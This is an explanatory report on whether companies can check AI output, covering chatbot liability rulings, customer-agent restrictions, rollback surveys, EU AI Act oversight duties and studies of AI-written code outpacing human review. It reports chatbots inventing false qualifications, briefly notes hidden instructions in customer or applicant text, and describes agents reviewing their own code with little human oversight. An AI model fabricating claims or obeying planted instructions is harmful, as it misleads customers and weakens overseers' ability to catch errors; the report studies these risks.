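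The practice also argued that customers know chatbots make mistakes and check what they read. The court disagreed, finding that many people trust a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. It did not decide whether a company is responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question, which would matter to a shop whose customers try to talk the agent into a refund. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and the ruling was not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

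An AI system's output can harm someone who isn't using it. In May 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for false statements about companies in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results (LG München I, 2026). The court treated the summaries as Google's own content. According to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, one summary described a publishing house and its subsidiary as "known for dubious business practices". The shop could have a similar problem if its agent falsely told customers that a particular courier steals parcels. The customers would have no reason to complain, and the courier might not hear of it for months.

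### How companies restrict customer-facing agents

Pan and colleagues found especially tight restrictions on agents that serve external users. Teams fixed the order of these agents' actions, limited them to chosen collections of documents, and required a person's approval at critical steps. Agents that dealt with clients and needed many instructions about what to avoid typically had very long prompts, some of more than 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

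For the kettle, the shop's software could make the agent identify the customer, find the order, ask what happened and apply the refund policy, always in that sequence. The agent would answer only from the current policy and the order record. A program would compare any amount or deadline in the reply with the shop's records before the customer saw it.

Limiting an agent to approved sources doesn't guarantee that its answers match them. In the German case, the practice said its contractor had built the chatbot using only the practice's website and FAQs. Neither side claimed that those texts contained the false qualifications. The chatbot made them up when a user asked directly.

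After the association complained, the practice switched the chatbot off and added two controls. A new instruction told it to answer neutrally when someone asked about specialists, and a filter removed the German word for "specialist doctor" from its replies. The filter reliably catches that word, but it would also block a true answer, since the practice advertised that some of its other doctors, including former ones, had specialist qualifications. The court treated the quick repair as evidence that the practice could have taken these steps before launch. A company can add such controls before launch only for questions it anticipates, so it should start with those where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

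When a check fails or the agent is unsure, it hands the conversation to an employee. This takes more staff in a live chat than in a queue of drafts. Suppose 240 cases a day need a person for five minutes each, or 20 hours of work. Three employees could clear them as drafts during a normal working day. But if 60 of them arrive as live chats in the same hour, they bring five hours of work, and the shop needs at least five employees available. With fewer, customers wait, or the shop loosens its threshold and lets more doubtful replies through.

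Companies can also release an agent gradually, for example by giving it 1% of chats at first and adding more if the results are good. Analyst Greg Carlucci of the research firm Gartner, quoted in the University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, argues that testing before launch has limits and that some adjustments become obvious only when customers use the agent.

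Gradual release limits the damage from common errors but is bad at finding rare ones. Suppose the agent reveals another customer's address once in every 5,000 conversations. A trial of 500 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a leak. If the shop moves to 50,000 conversations a day, it can expect ten leaks a day. Agents in Pan and colleagues' survey varied this much in scale, with 43% serving hundreds of users a day and 26% serving between tens of thousands and more than a million. The shop should therefore test for data leaks deliberately before launch, use a program to block confidential fields, and keep sampling conversations after full release, including those that nobody complained about.

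### Agents that companies withdrew

Sinch, which sells the infrastructure that businesses use to send messages, emails and calls, surveyed 2,527 senior managers in early 2026. Its report, *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), reports that 74% of the companies that had deployed a customer-facing agent had been forced to shut one down or return to an earlier version or process. The figure was 81% among companies that described their safety controls as fully mature.

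The most common main cause was exposure of personal or customer data, at 31%, followed by false statements or risk to the brand, at 22%. Another 16% blamed a lack of records showing what had gone wrong. Without those records, a company can't confirm that it has fixed the problem.

Sinch has a commercial interest in these results. The cover of the North American edition of its report, *The AI Production Paradox*, reads "The problem isn't your AI. It's your comms infrastructure." The survey's main conclusion is that satisfaction with this infrastructure predicts successful deployment better than spending or mature guardrails do. But a manager whose agent works well is probably happier with the supplier too, so the correlation doesn't show that better infrastructure causes success.

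The survey drew its respondents from an independent panel, included only companies with at least 1,000 employees, and excluded those with no plans for AI in customer communications, according to Sinch's *About "The AI Production Paradox" research* (2026). Sinch's press release (2026) gives the 74% as a share of all "enterprises", but in the report it is a share of those that had deployed an agent. Since 62% of the surveyed companies had agents in use, the share of all respondents is probably closer to half. The figure also doesn't show how many customers a failure affected or how long the agent was out of use.

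The 81% is harder to interpret. Sinch plausibly argues that companies with mature guardrails monitor their agents more closely and so notice failures that others miss. Suppose serious faults occur at 90% of companies of both kinds. If those with mature guardrails notice nine in ten of these faults and the others notice eight in ten, their withdrawal rates will be 81% and 72%, even though their agents are equally good.

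Alternatively, the mature companies' agents may really have failed more often. These companies may run more agents on more channels, or may have run them for longer, which gives each company more chances of at least one failure. They may also use agents for riskier work. Some may have had a bad failure first, then invested in guardrails that they now consider mature.

Daniel Morris, Sinch's chief product officer, treats the rollback figure as a sign of both failure and successful detection in the same press release. Morris argues that if governance solved the problem, the most mature teams would have fewer rollbacks, but also says that higher rates reflect better monitoring and "not weaker performance". The survey has no error rates, so readers can't tell from it whether a team with more rollbacks makes more errors or catches more of them. IT Brew's *AI customer communications agents have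 a governance problem* notes that companies also rated the maturity of their own guardrails.

The 7-point gap between 74% and 81% is also smaller than some regional differences. In North America, 63% of companies had withdrawn an agent, 11 points below the global average. If mature companies were more common in some regions than others, that alone could create part of the gap. Settling the question would require checking random samples of conversations from both kinds of company to the same standard, then comparing the errors found with those each company already knew about.

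### What European law requires of human reviewers

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. It divides the duties between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 covers the design. According to DATUREX's *Art. 14 AI Act*, which reproduces the text, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The versions published by Mishcon de Reya and activeMind.legal list what the overseer must be able to do:

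- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

If refunds were a high-risk use, a bare yes-or-no request to approve one would fall well short of this list because it gives the employee nothing to interpret.

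The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the company using the system to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The company must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

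These rules exclude some weak forms of review, such as review by an untrained clerk who can't reject a decision. But they don't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and reviewers with training and authority could still miss most mistakes. The physicians in Pakistan had trained for this task, and flawed advice still lowered their scores.

The division of duties between providers and deployers adds to the problem. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes responsibility for reducing automation bias as unevenly split. Providers must make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias, but deployers set each reviewer's caseload and the time allowed per case. An on-screen warning will not help much if reviewers have too little time to inspect each case.

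Under a special rule for the financial sector in Article 26, a bank counts as meeting its monitoring duty if it follows the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. It also keeps the AI system's logs with the records that financial law already requires. The bank therefore doesn't need a second monitoring system, but it must still assign competent people to oversight. If it uses AI to help assess loan applicants, for example, it needs staff who can understand and overrule the AI's assessments.

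None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules. National Law Review lists medical devices and machinery as examples.

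### An internal tool with heavier duties

Suppose the shop also uses an internal AI tool to rank job applicants, and only its recruiters see the ranking. From December 2027, the shop will have to give trained people the authority to overrule the tool, monitor it regularly, and keep its logs for at least six months. It will also have to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk AI system to make or support decisions about them. If the shop uses the tool to rank employees for promotion, it must tell them and their representatives before it starts.

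The refund chatbot talks to thousands of customers, but shop refunds are not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the Act doesn't require the shop to assign trained overseers to it. The main requirement is to make clear to customers that they are dealing with an AI system. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the amendment left the start date for this requirement at 2 August 2026. The shop can still be liable for what the chatbot says, as Air Canada was.

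The difference makes sense because a mistake about a refund is easier to correct. A customer wrongly denied $48 can complain, and the shop can pay later. But once the shop has hired someone else, an applicant who was wrongly rejected can't get the job, and probably never learns how the tool ranked them.

Hiring errors are also easy for the shop to miss. It eventually notices when it has chosen someone unsuitable, but it rarely finds out when it has turned away a good applicant.

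Suppose 1,000 people apply and the tool puts 50 on a shortlist. A recruiter who reads those 50 applications carefully can remove weak candidates but can't find good ones among the other 950. If 2% of the rejected applicants should have been on the shortlist, the company has lost 19 good candidates, even though its records show that a person reviewed every applicant who went forward. To find such errors, a recruiter has to read some of the rejected applications without seeing the tool's ranking. A random sample of 150 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of the 19.

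### What comes from the audience and what from the stakes

Uses with the same audience can need different checks. The shop's tools for drafting refunds and ranking applicants need very different checks, though employees are the first readers of both. A chatbot that gives opening hours and an agent that pays refunds also need different checks, though both face customers.

| Use | Who sees the result first | What an error can do | Checks it needs most |
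|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting refund replies | Employee | Waste a few minutes if caught | Reading the draft against the order and policy |
| Ranking job applicants | Employee | Cost someone a job, with no sign of the error | Trained reviewers, logs and a sample of rejections |
| Giving opening hours in a chat | Customer | Cause a wasted trip | One approved source and occasional sampling |
| Paying refunds in a chat | Customer | Send money that the shop may not get back | Fixed limits, approval of large payments and a check of the payment record |

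How much time the shop has to check a reply and how it learns of mistakes depend mostly on whether the reply goes to an employee or a customer. An employee can wait for a slow check and correct an error before it leaves the shop. A customer is waiting for an answer, may not recognise an error and may act on it before the shop finds out. The shop is also legally responsible for misleading customers, because they rely on what it tells them.

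The higher the stakes, the lower the error rate must be and the more the shop should spend to reach it. The applicant ranking therefore needs more checking than the opening hours, even though customers never see the ranking. When the check has to happen depends on how easily a mistake can be reversed. The shop can correct a wrong note on an order the next day, but it needs to check a payment or a job rejection before either takes effect.

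The risk of manipulation is separate and depends on whose text the agent reads. The refund agent reads customers' messages in both versions, and the hiring tool reads applications from people who want a high ranking. Both need protection from hidden instructions, even though employees see the results first.

When a shop goes from using AI for drafts to letting an agent answer customers and pay refunds, it changes at once who sees the mistakes and how easily they can be undone. It could instead let the agent answer customers while employees still approve every payment. If errors then rise, the shop will know that the conversations caused them, and employees will still be able to stop a wrong refund before it is paid.

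## What happens when AI writes code faster than people can review it?

If employees must approve every payment, the shop's agent can pay only as many refunds as they have time to check. That limit is the shop's verification capacity, or how much work it can check to the required standard in a given time. Software has the best data on AI output exceeding this capacity, because the systems that store code record who wrote each change, who reviewed it and when.

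A developer who wants to change a program opens a pull request, a proposed set of edits with a description. Automated tests run on the edits, and other developers, called reviewers, read and comment on them, then approve them or ask for revisions. Once the edits are approved, the developer merges them into the main version of the program. Suppose the shop wants its refund code to count the 30 days from delivery instead of from purchase. A coding agent may write the change in two minutes, while a reviewer needs twenty to work out what else depends on that date.

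### A company that ordered twice the output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

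It is harder to establish how much of that rise came from AI, since the order itself, the time of year and many other things also affect output. He and colleagues used the fact that developers started using AI in different months. They compared the change in each developer's output after starting with the output of colleagues in the same month, including 113 who never appeared in the AI tools' usage logs. Their main model is:

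log(monthly pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of the month + 0.11 × (has started using AI) + 0.025 × log(1 + AI-written lines so far)

The 0.11 means that pull requests rise by about 12% when a developer starts using AI. At the amount of use typical of April 2026, the two AI terms add up to 0.38. Since e^0.38 is 1.46, the model's estimated effect of AI is 46% more pull requests.

This is a causal effect only if AI users' output would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues'. The two groups' output moved together before adoption, which supports the assumption, but a developer might have started using AI and changed other habits in the same month. The estimate for accumulated use is weaker evidence, because productive developers also accumulate more AI-written lines. Two stricter methods, which never use existing AI users as the comparison group, estimated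 average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant by the usual standard.

Output also rose for everyone in early 2026, whether or not they used AI, and the data can't show how much of that rise came from better models or AI reviewers. He and colleagues therefore conclude that AI raised the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.09 times.

Developers apparently didn't split their work into smaller pieces to meet such a target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The added lines may still be padding, since AI code tends to be wordy, and none of these checks measures how much the code accomplishes.

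### Where the extra review went

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. AI reviewers made up most of the difference.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

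People commented on more changes than before, even though the share they commented on fell. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, people commented on about 39, and 11 had no human review. By the end, the company was producing about 310 in the same time. People commented on about 65 of those, roughly two-thirds more than before, and about 99 had no human review, nine times as many as before.

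Much of the remaining human review was thin. About half of all pull requests had an approval without a comment, both before and after. The median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled while their commented reviews stayed at about three a month, though a reviewer may read code carefully and still approve it without a comment.

Review also became slower. After the order, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others from the first human review to a decision, even after He and colleagues accounted for their size. Among pull requests that a person commented on, the slowest tenth had taken more than 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold rose to 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays shrank in 2026, but only because more changes skipped this kind of review.

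### What reverts can reveal about quality

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests across the company, and their share didn't rise when individual developers started using AI. If weaker review had let through a lot of broken code, reverts should have become more common, so this is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

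An unchanged revert rate is poor evidence that code quality stayed the same. Suppose new refund code counts the refund period from the date the courier collected the parcel, not the date it arrived. Some customers are refused refunds because they lost two or three days, and most of them accept the refusal. Developers won't revert the change if nobody has noticed the mistake. When a developer finds it months later, they will probably correct one line in a new pull request, which counts as a bug fix rather than a revert.

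Bug fixes grew faster than other work. At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bug fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. They found no sign that developers were especially likely to open a bug fix within a week or two of merging an AI-written change, but this check would miss faults that take longer to surface and faults that someone else repairs.

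Rapid growth also lowers the share of reverts, because changes are often reverted some time after they are merged. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes in one month and 1,300 in the next, and 2% of each month's changes get reverted a month later. The 20 reverts in the second month then equal only 1.5% of that month's merged changes, although the code is no better. Even if the share stays constant, the company has three times as many reverts to deal with when the volume triples.

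AI-written pull requests were about 7 percentage points less likely to be reverts than other pull requests by the same developers. A revert undoes an earlier change, so this difference doesn't show whether AI-written code needed to be undone less often.

### More code, few more releases

Faster coding helps users only if it leads to software they can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been active in the same week a year earlier, then compared the two groups' activity 21 to 30 weeks later.

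One study examined three kinds of AI coding tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that complete a task on their own. Together, they raised the number of commits, which are saved sets of related edits, by 180%, but raised the number of releases, the packaged versions that developers publish, by only 30%.

People might adopt new tools when they are about to be busy anyway, so Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two products without AI. Commits showed no lasting rise after people adopted one product and rose 23% after they adopted the other, far less than the 109% for agents that work alongside the developer.

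The 180% increase in commits is the sum of three estimates: 36% for autocomplete, 109% for agents working alongside the developer and 34% for agents working alone. The 30% increase in releases includes only the first two kinds of tool, because agents working alone can't publish a release and so count as adding nothing. Without those agents, commits still increase much more than releases, by 145% compared with 30%.

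Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines what arrives from the stage before with human effort. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by:

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly a stage's output depends on the input it receives. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is how easily more of that input can make up for a lack of human effort. When σ is zero, extra input is useless without more human effort. When it is above 1, a large enough supply of code could largely replace the people who turn it into finished software. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so code is a poor substitute for human effort.

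With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so A is 3.28. The formula then gives (0.75 × 3.28^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3) = 1.54, or 54% more files changed. The third column below shows the results of applying the formula again at each later stage.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, from the formula | All three kinds of tool, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | starting value | +1,630% |
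| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +180% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +19% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +30% |

With these values, even unlimited free code would raise releases by less than 10%. Agents that work alongside developers raised releases by 20%, so they must do more than supply code. Demirer and colleagues suggest that these agents also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for review. After these stages, fewer human bottlenecks remain before release.

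The 0.25 figure is rough because it comes from fitting two numbers to five data points and assumes that every stage works the same way. Demirer and colleagues call the result suggestive. The estimate also can't establish how far a current agent could replace a reviewer, because the data come from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022.

### Is review what holds software back?

Neither study isolates review as the cause of the gap. Demirer and colleagues count pull requests when developers open them, not when they merge them. Review, integration, design decisions and the choice of what to publish all come between the 150% increase in pull requests and the 30% increase in releases. The release count can also miss increased output, because a team that publishes once a month can put twice as many improvements into each release without publishing more often.

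At the company that He and colleagues studied, review didn't stop the extra code. Developers merged 91% of their pull requests before the order and 85% by the end, a small drop compared with the tripling in volume. The shortage of verification capacity mainly led to longer waits and less human review.

The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Demirer and colleagues measured how much people used each month's new apps in their first three months, based on ratings for iPhone apps and downloads from Google's Android and Chrome stores. Total use didn't rise in any of the three stores. Review can't directly explain this either, because these apps had already passed whatever checks their developers made.

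Many of the extra apps may not be very good. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. But people also have limited attention and may not have found the good ones yet. Demirer and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations. More thorough checking would help with poor quality but wouldn't help people find good apps.

### How AI reviewers compare with people

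AI reviewers can take on far more work than people, so the company's switch makes sense if the AI reviewers' comments are useful. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviewers in 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Each conversation was about a particular block of changed code, and AI agents started 56% of them.

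More than 95% of the agents' comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements. Human reviewers did this too, but they also asked why the author had made a choice, requested tests and explained how the project works. Few authors discussed anything with the agents, and 85% to 87% of the conversations that an agent started ended after its first comment.

Developers adopted 56.5% of code suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI agents. They therefore reviewed about six AI suggestions for each one they adopted, compared with fewer than two human suggestions. The adopted AI suggestions also increased the code's length and complexity more than the adopted human ones did.

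The 83% of suggestions that developers didn't adopt weren't necessarily wrong. A developer can ignore an agent's comment without consequence, but a colleague may refuse to approve the change until the developer responds. Some AI comments are correct but too trivial to act on. The adoption rate is also a poor guide to missed defects, because a reviewer that makes one good suggestion, which is adopted, has a rate of 100% even if it overlooks five serious faults. To measure what AI reviewers miss, a company would have to run them on changes with known faults, as the shop did with its refund judge.

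Newer agents may write better review comments than the ones studied. The study also offers little evidence about AI reviewing AI. Only 928 of the conversations involved an agent commenting on agent-written code, and in 94% of those the same agent had written the code, which makes it more likely to miss its own mistakes. People needed 11.8% more rounds of discussion to review AI-written code than human-written code.

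### What reviewers say helps

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them with heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. About 9% of the people they invited gave usable answers. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

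Of those who could compare, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-assisted coding, and 22% found it easier. Oversized pull requests had become more common for 60% and less common for 13%. Authors who couldn't explain their own changes had become more common for 49% and less common for 26%. One interviewee said of authors in a hurry, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

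AI review hadn't solved the problem of volume. Developers who used it were slightly more likely to have trouble keeping up than those who didn't, probably because the busiest reviewers had the most reason to try it. Of those who used it, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made them faster. But people can misjudge their own checking, like the programmers who were confident in their work but missed hidden defects.

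Apart from using AI, the measures respondents picked most often make the author do more before a colleague sees the change. When choosing the two most helpful measures they had used or seen, 27% picked self-review by the author, 26% picked giving reviewers more information about what the author intended, and 19% picked writing down knowledge about the code that had existed only in people's heads. Coding agents can use that written knowledge too.

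Some useful measures rank low because few teams have tried them. Only 11% of respondents put blocking pull requests above a certain size in their top two measures, but only 18% had seen it used. That is about six in ten of those who had seen it, close to the share for self-review. The shop could easily test a size limit by rejecting any agent-written change above 300 lines for a month and comparing how long reviews take and how many planted faults reviewers find.

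Reviews have also shifted towards design and purpose, according to 71% of the reviewers surveyed, while 14% disagreed. This is a good use of people's time if AI reviewers catch the small mistakes. But the interviews suggest that reviewers are also making this shift because there is too much code to read every line. Those who skip the details for that reason may not know whether anything else has checked those details.

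### Does every change need a human reader?

Some companies have stopped requiring human review. Newman and colleagues describe "factories" at OpenAI and the software company StrongDM in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement. StrongDM tells its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". In contrast, guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and from Debian, a project that maintains an operating system, require a person to review every pull request.

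The best argument for dropping the requirement that someone approve the code is that people often approve it without much checking. In the experiment with a coding agent, people who were looking for problems fixed only 39% of the hidden defects. A developer with twice as many pull requests to approve is unlikely to do better. In that case, the requirement slows the work and leaves a record that makes the code look safer than it is. Developers might prevent more faults by spending the review time on specifications, better tests and ways to undo a bad release quickly.

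The best argument for keeping human review is that a company needs people who understand its software and can take responsibility for it. Tests check only what somebody thought to specify, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed their tests. An AI reviewer may share the coding agent's misunderstanding of what the company wanted. People also learn how a program works by reading changes to it. One developer told Newman and colleagues that reading changes was their main way of knowing what was happening in the product. A team that stops reviewing code may notice no harm for a year, then face a serious failure in code that nobody on the team understands.

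Neither side has good data on what matters most, which is how many serious faults reach users with and without human review. Stable revert rates are too weak as evidence to justify removing human reviewers. But requiring a person to approve every change is also hard to defend if reviewers don't have time to read the code. He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests can be merged without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer review.

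Suppose the shop's agents produce 180 changes a week and its developers can read 60 properly. About 20 of the changes affect payments or customer data, where a mistake could cost money or expose someone's address. The developers could read all 20, then 30 others that touch unfamiliar or heavily used code. The remaining 130 mostly change wording and layout, and the developers could read a random 10 of them, just as the shop samples unreviewed refunds. If they skimmed all 180 instead, they would have only a third of the time they need for each payment change.

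### Human review at AI companies

AI companies face this problem earlier than other companies because AI already writes most of their code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Engineers still had to approve that code.

Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This suggests that people remain involved in most of the work, but it doesn't measure how many changes they review. A developer who tells an agent to try a different approach has steered the change, even if they never read the final code. A person may also have read and approved some of the other 12% before release.

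At Anthropic, Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, and nobody on the team keeps a complete mental model of the program, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. In another example, a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. Many rounds of review can therefore include little checking of the new code. The team also acknowledged that it still lacked one of the controls it wanted.

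These accounts show that AI writes most of the code and that people still direct or approve much of it, but not how often an engineer reads a change closely enough to find a fault. "Subject to approval" would accurately describe both line-by-line reading and the silent approvals on half the pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied.

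## Does the capacity to check decide which AI applications companies adopt?

The software company that doubled its output kept using coding agents after its human reviewers fell behind. For other kinds of work, a company may decide against AI because checking the output would take about as long as doing the work. A calculation for a single company shows when that happens.

### When AI saves time

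AI saves time on a task only if checking its work, redoing the bad parts and dealing with missed errors take less time than doing the task without AI. Suppose the shop has two tasks that each take 30 minutes by hand. One is copying prices, sizes and delivery terms from a supplier's catalogue into a database. The other is working out whether a contract obliges the supplier to pay for cracked kettles.

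| | Data extraction | Legal analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task by hand | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Checking the AI's work | 3 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Share of AI work that someone has to redo | 5% | 15% |
| Average time spent redoing it | 1.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Total with AI | 4.5 minutes | 29.5 minutes |

With these invented figures, AI saves 25.5 minutes on each catalogue page and 30 seconds on each contract.

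Huang and colleagues use the same sum in their model of a worker deciding whether to check, and add C_a, the cost of using the AI:

cost of delegating = C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × C_w

The last term covers only the errors that the worker notices and corrects, but a company also has to count the errors nobody notices. If the lawyer catches 80% of the AI's errors and has to redo 15% of the analyses as a result, another 3.75% contain errors that get through. If each of those takes ten hours to put right, the average rises by 22.5 minutes, to 52 minutes. But lawyers make mistakes without AI too. If 3.75% of their unaided analyses contain errors that take as long to put right, both averages rise by 22.5 minutes and using AI is still 30 seconds faster.

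The example also separates the value of a better model from the value of faster checking. A model that never made mistakes would cut the legal task only to 25 minutes if the lawyer still checked every analysis. Halving the checking time with the existing model would cut it to 17. If the lawyer trusted the better model enough to check only half of its analyses, the average would fall to about 15 minutes, so part of a better model's value comes from reducing the checking needed.

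Ahuja draws the same distinction, arguing that AI is worthwhile even with full review when checking takes much less effort than producing, as in extracting data, but not when checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding. The experiment did not test this claim, because Ahuja measured how much output people would need to inspect, not how long each inspection takes. It found large differences between tasks. Every model extracted every field correctly from artificial fund documents. On summaries of real company filings, the models' stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right claims from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.52), so a reviewer would have little basis for skipping any claims.

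Good data on checking time are scarce. Gaetano (2026), in *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI*, reports for accountants that verification takes up part of the time AI saves. Ahuja points out that the best-known productivity experiments, which found 56% less time on a coding task and 40% less on professional writing, didn't measure how long checking took. Their times include any checking that participants chose to do, but not a colleague's later review.

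Observed checking times can also be shorter than the time needed to find errors. In the experiment with hidden defects in an agent's code, people spent about half as long on tasks where they missed the defect as on tasks where they fixed it. A company that measured only the shorter times would conclude that checking takes little time, when its employees were missing the errors.

### How many items a team can check

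Ten reviewers who each check for six hours a day have 3,600 minutes between them, enough to check 1,200 items at three minutes each. If an agent produces 1,500 items a day, the backlog grows by 300 a day, and a faster agent would make it grow faster. At 300 a day, the backlog reaches 6,000 items after 20 working days, which would take the reviewers five full days to check.

Ten reviewers can get through 1,200 items a day only if somebody else redoes the bad ones. In data extraction, 5% of the items are bad, so 60 have to be redone each day, which takes 30 hours by hand and requires five more employees. If the ten reviewers redo the bad items themselves, they finish 800 a day, still far more than the 120 they could do without AI. In legal analysis, the same ten people would finish 122 a day with AI and 120 without it.

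The number of items the team can handle is the reviewers' total minutes divided by the product of the minutes per check and the share of items they check. If the shop can use the agent's confidence scores to limit review to 40% of items, the ten reviewers can support 3,000 items a day instead of 1,200. As the medical audits showed, that share varies a lot between models of similar accuracy.

Hiring more reviewers is harder when checking takes specialist knowledge. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), a paper on dictating to AI systems, argues that a hospital can't hand this work to general reviewers because only a physician would notice an invented drug dosage. The paper attributes regulated industries' hesitancy about voice AI to the cost of such checks. That is plausible, but strict privacy rules would also make these industries hesitant.

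### An economic theory of scarce checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu extend this argument to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (February 2026). They argue that as AI agents become able to do most work, growth will depend on how much of that work people can verify.

Their argument begins with the falling cost of automating a task:

cost to automate = H / (K_C × (A + K_IP))

H measures how uncertain and complex the task is, K_C is the amount of computing power, A is public knowledge and K_IP is the company's private knowledge. Doubling the computing power halves the cost.

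They argue that checking gets cheaper much more slowly, because it depends on people:

cost to verify = w × t / S

S is the checker's experience, w is the checker's pay, and t is the time until the result shows whether the work was right. t ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for an investment in a startup. The formula doesn't include computing power. Experience makes checking quicker but raises pay. For example, an expert with twice the experience and three times the pay costs 50% more per check.

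This broader idea of cost includes both the minutes a reviewer spends and the time during which the company could be liable for an unnoticed error, even if nobody is working on the case.

Tasks fall into four kinds, depending on what they cost to automate and to verify. A task is cheap to automate if an agent costs less than a person, and affordable to verify if checking costs less than the most the company would pay for the check. The examples are from the shop.

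| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone: comparing a refund with the order price | Runaway Risk Zone: deciding who cracked the lid |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone: repairing a kettle, then testing it | Pure Tacit Zone: choosing a supplier for the next ten years |

Catalini and colleagues' main measure of risk is the measurability gap, the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. It can understate the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply but nobody can afford to verify. Suppose 70% of tasks are cheap to automate, 50% are affordable to verify, and 40% are both. Then 30% of all tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. The gap is only 20 percentage points, because it also subtracts the 10% that people can afford to verify but agents can't yet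 do cheaply.

Companies also have a financial reason to deploy work they haven't checked, because they keep the savings while other people bear some of the losses. If the shop stops reviewing refusals, it saves the reviewers' pay and keeps the money the agent wrongly refused to refund. Catalini and colleagues call the resulting harm to others a "Trojan Horse" externality.

Incentives like these weaken the claim that checking decides what companies adopt. Catalini and colleagues say that chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first because people could verify them in seconds. But for longer and riskier tasks, they expect competition to push companies into deploying work they can't verify. On this account, a shortage of checking limits how much useful work companies get from AI, but doesn't necessarily stop them from using it.

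The model's limit on useful work also comes partly from its assumption that only verifiable agent work is productive. In practice, if an agent gets 98% of its unreviewed refunds right, most of those refunds are still useful to the shop and its customers.

### Does checking stay tied to human time?

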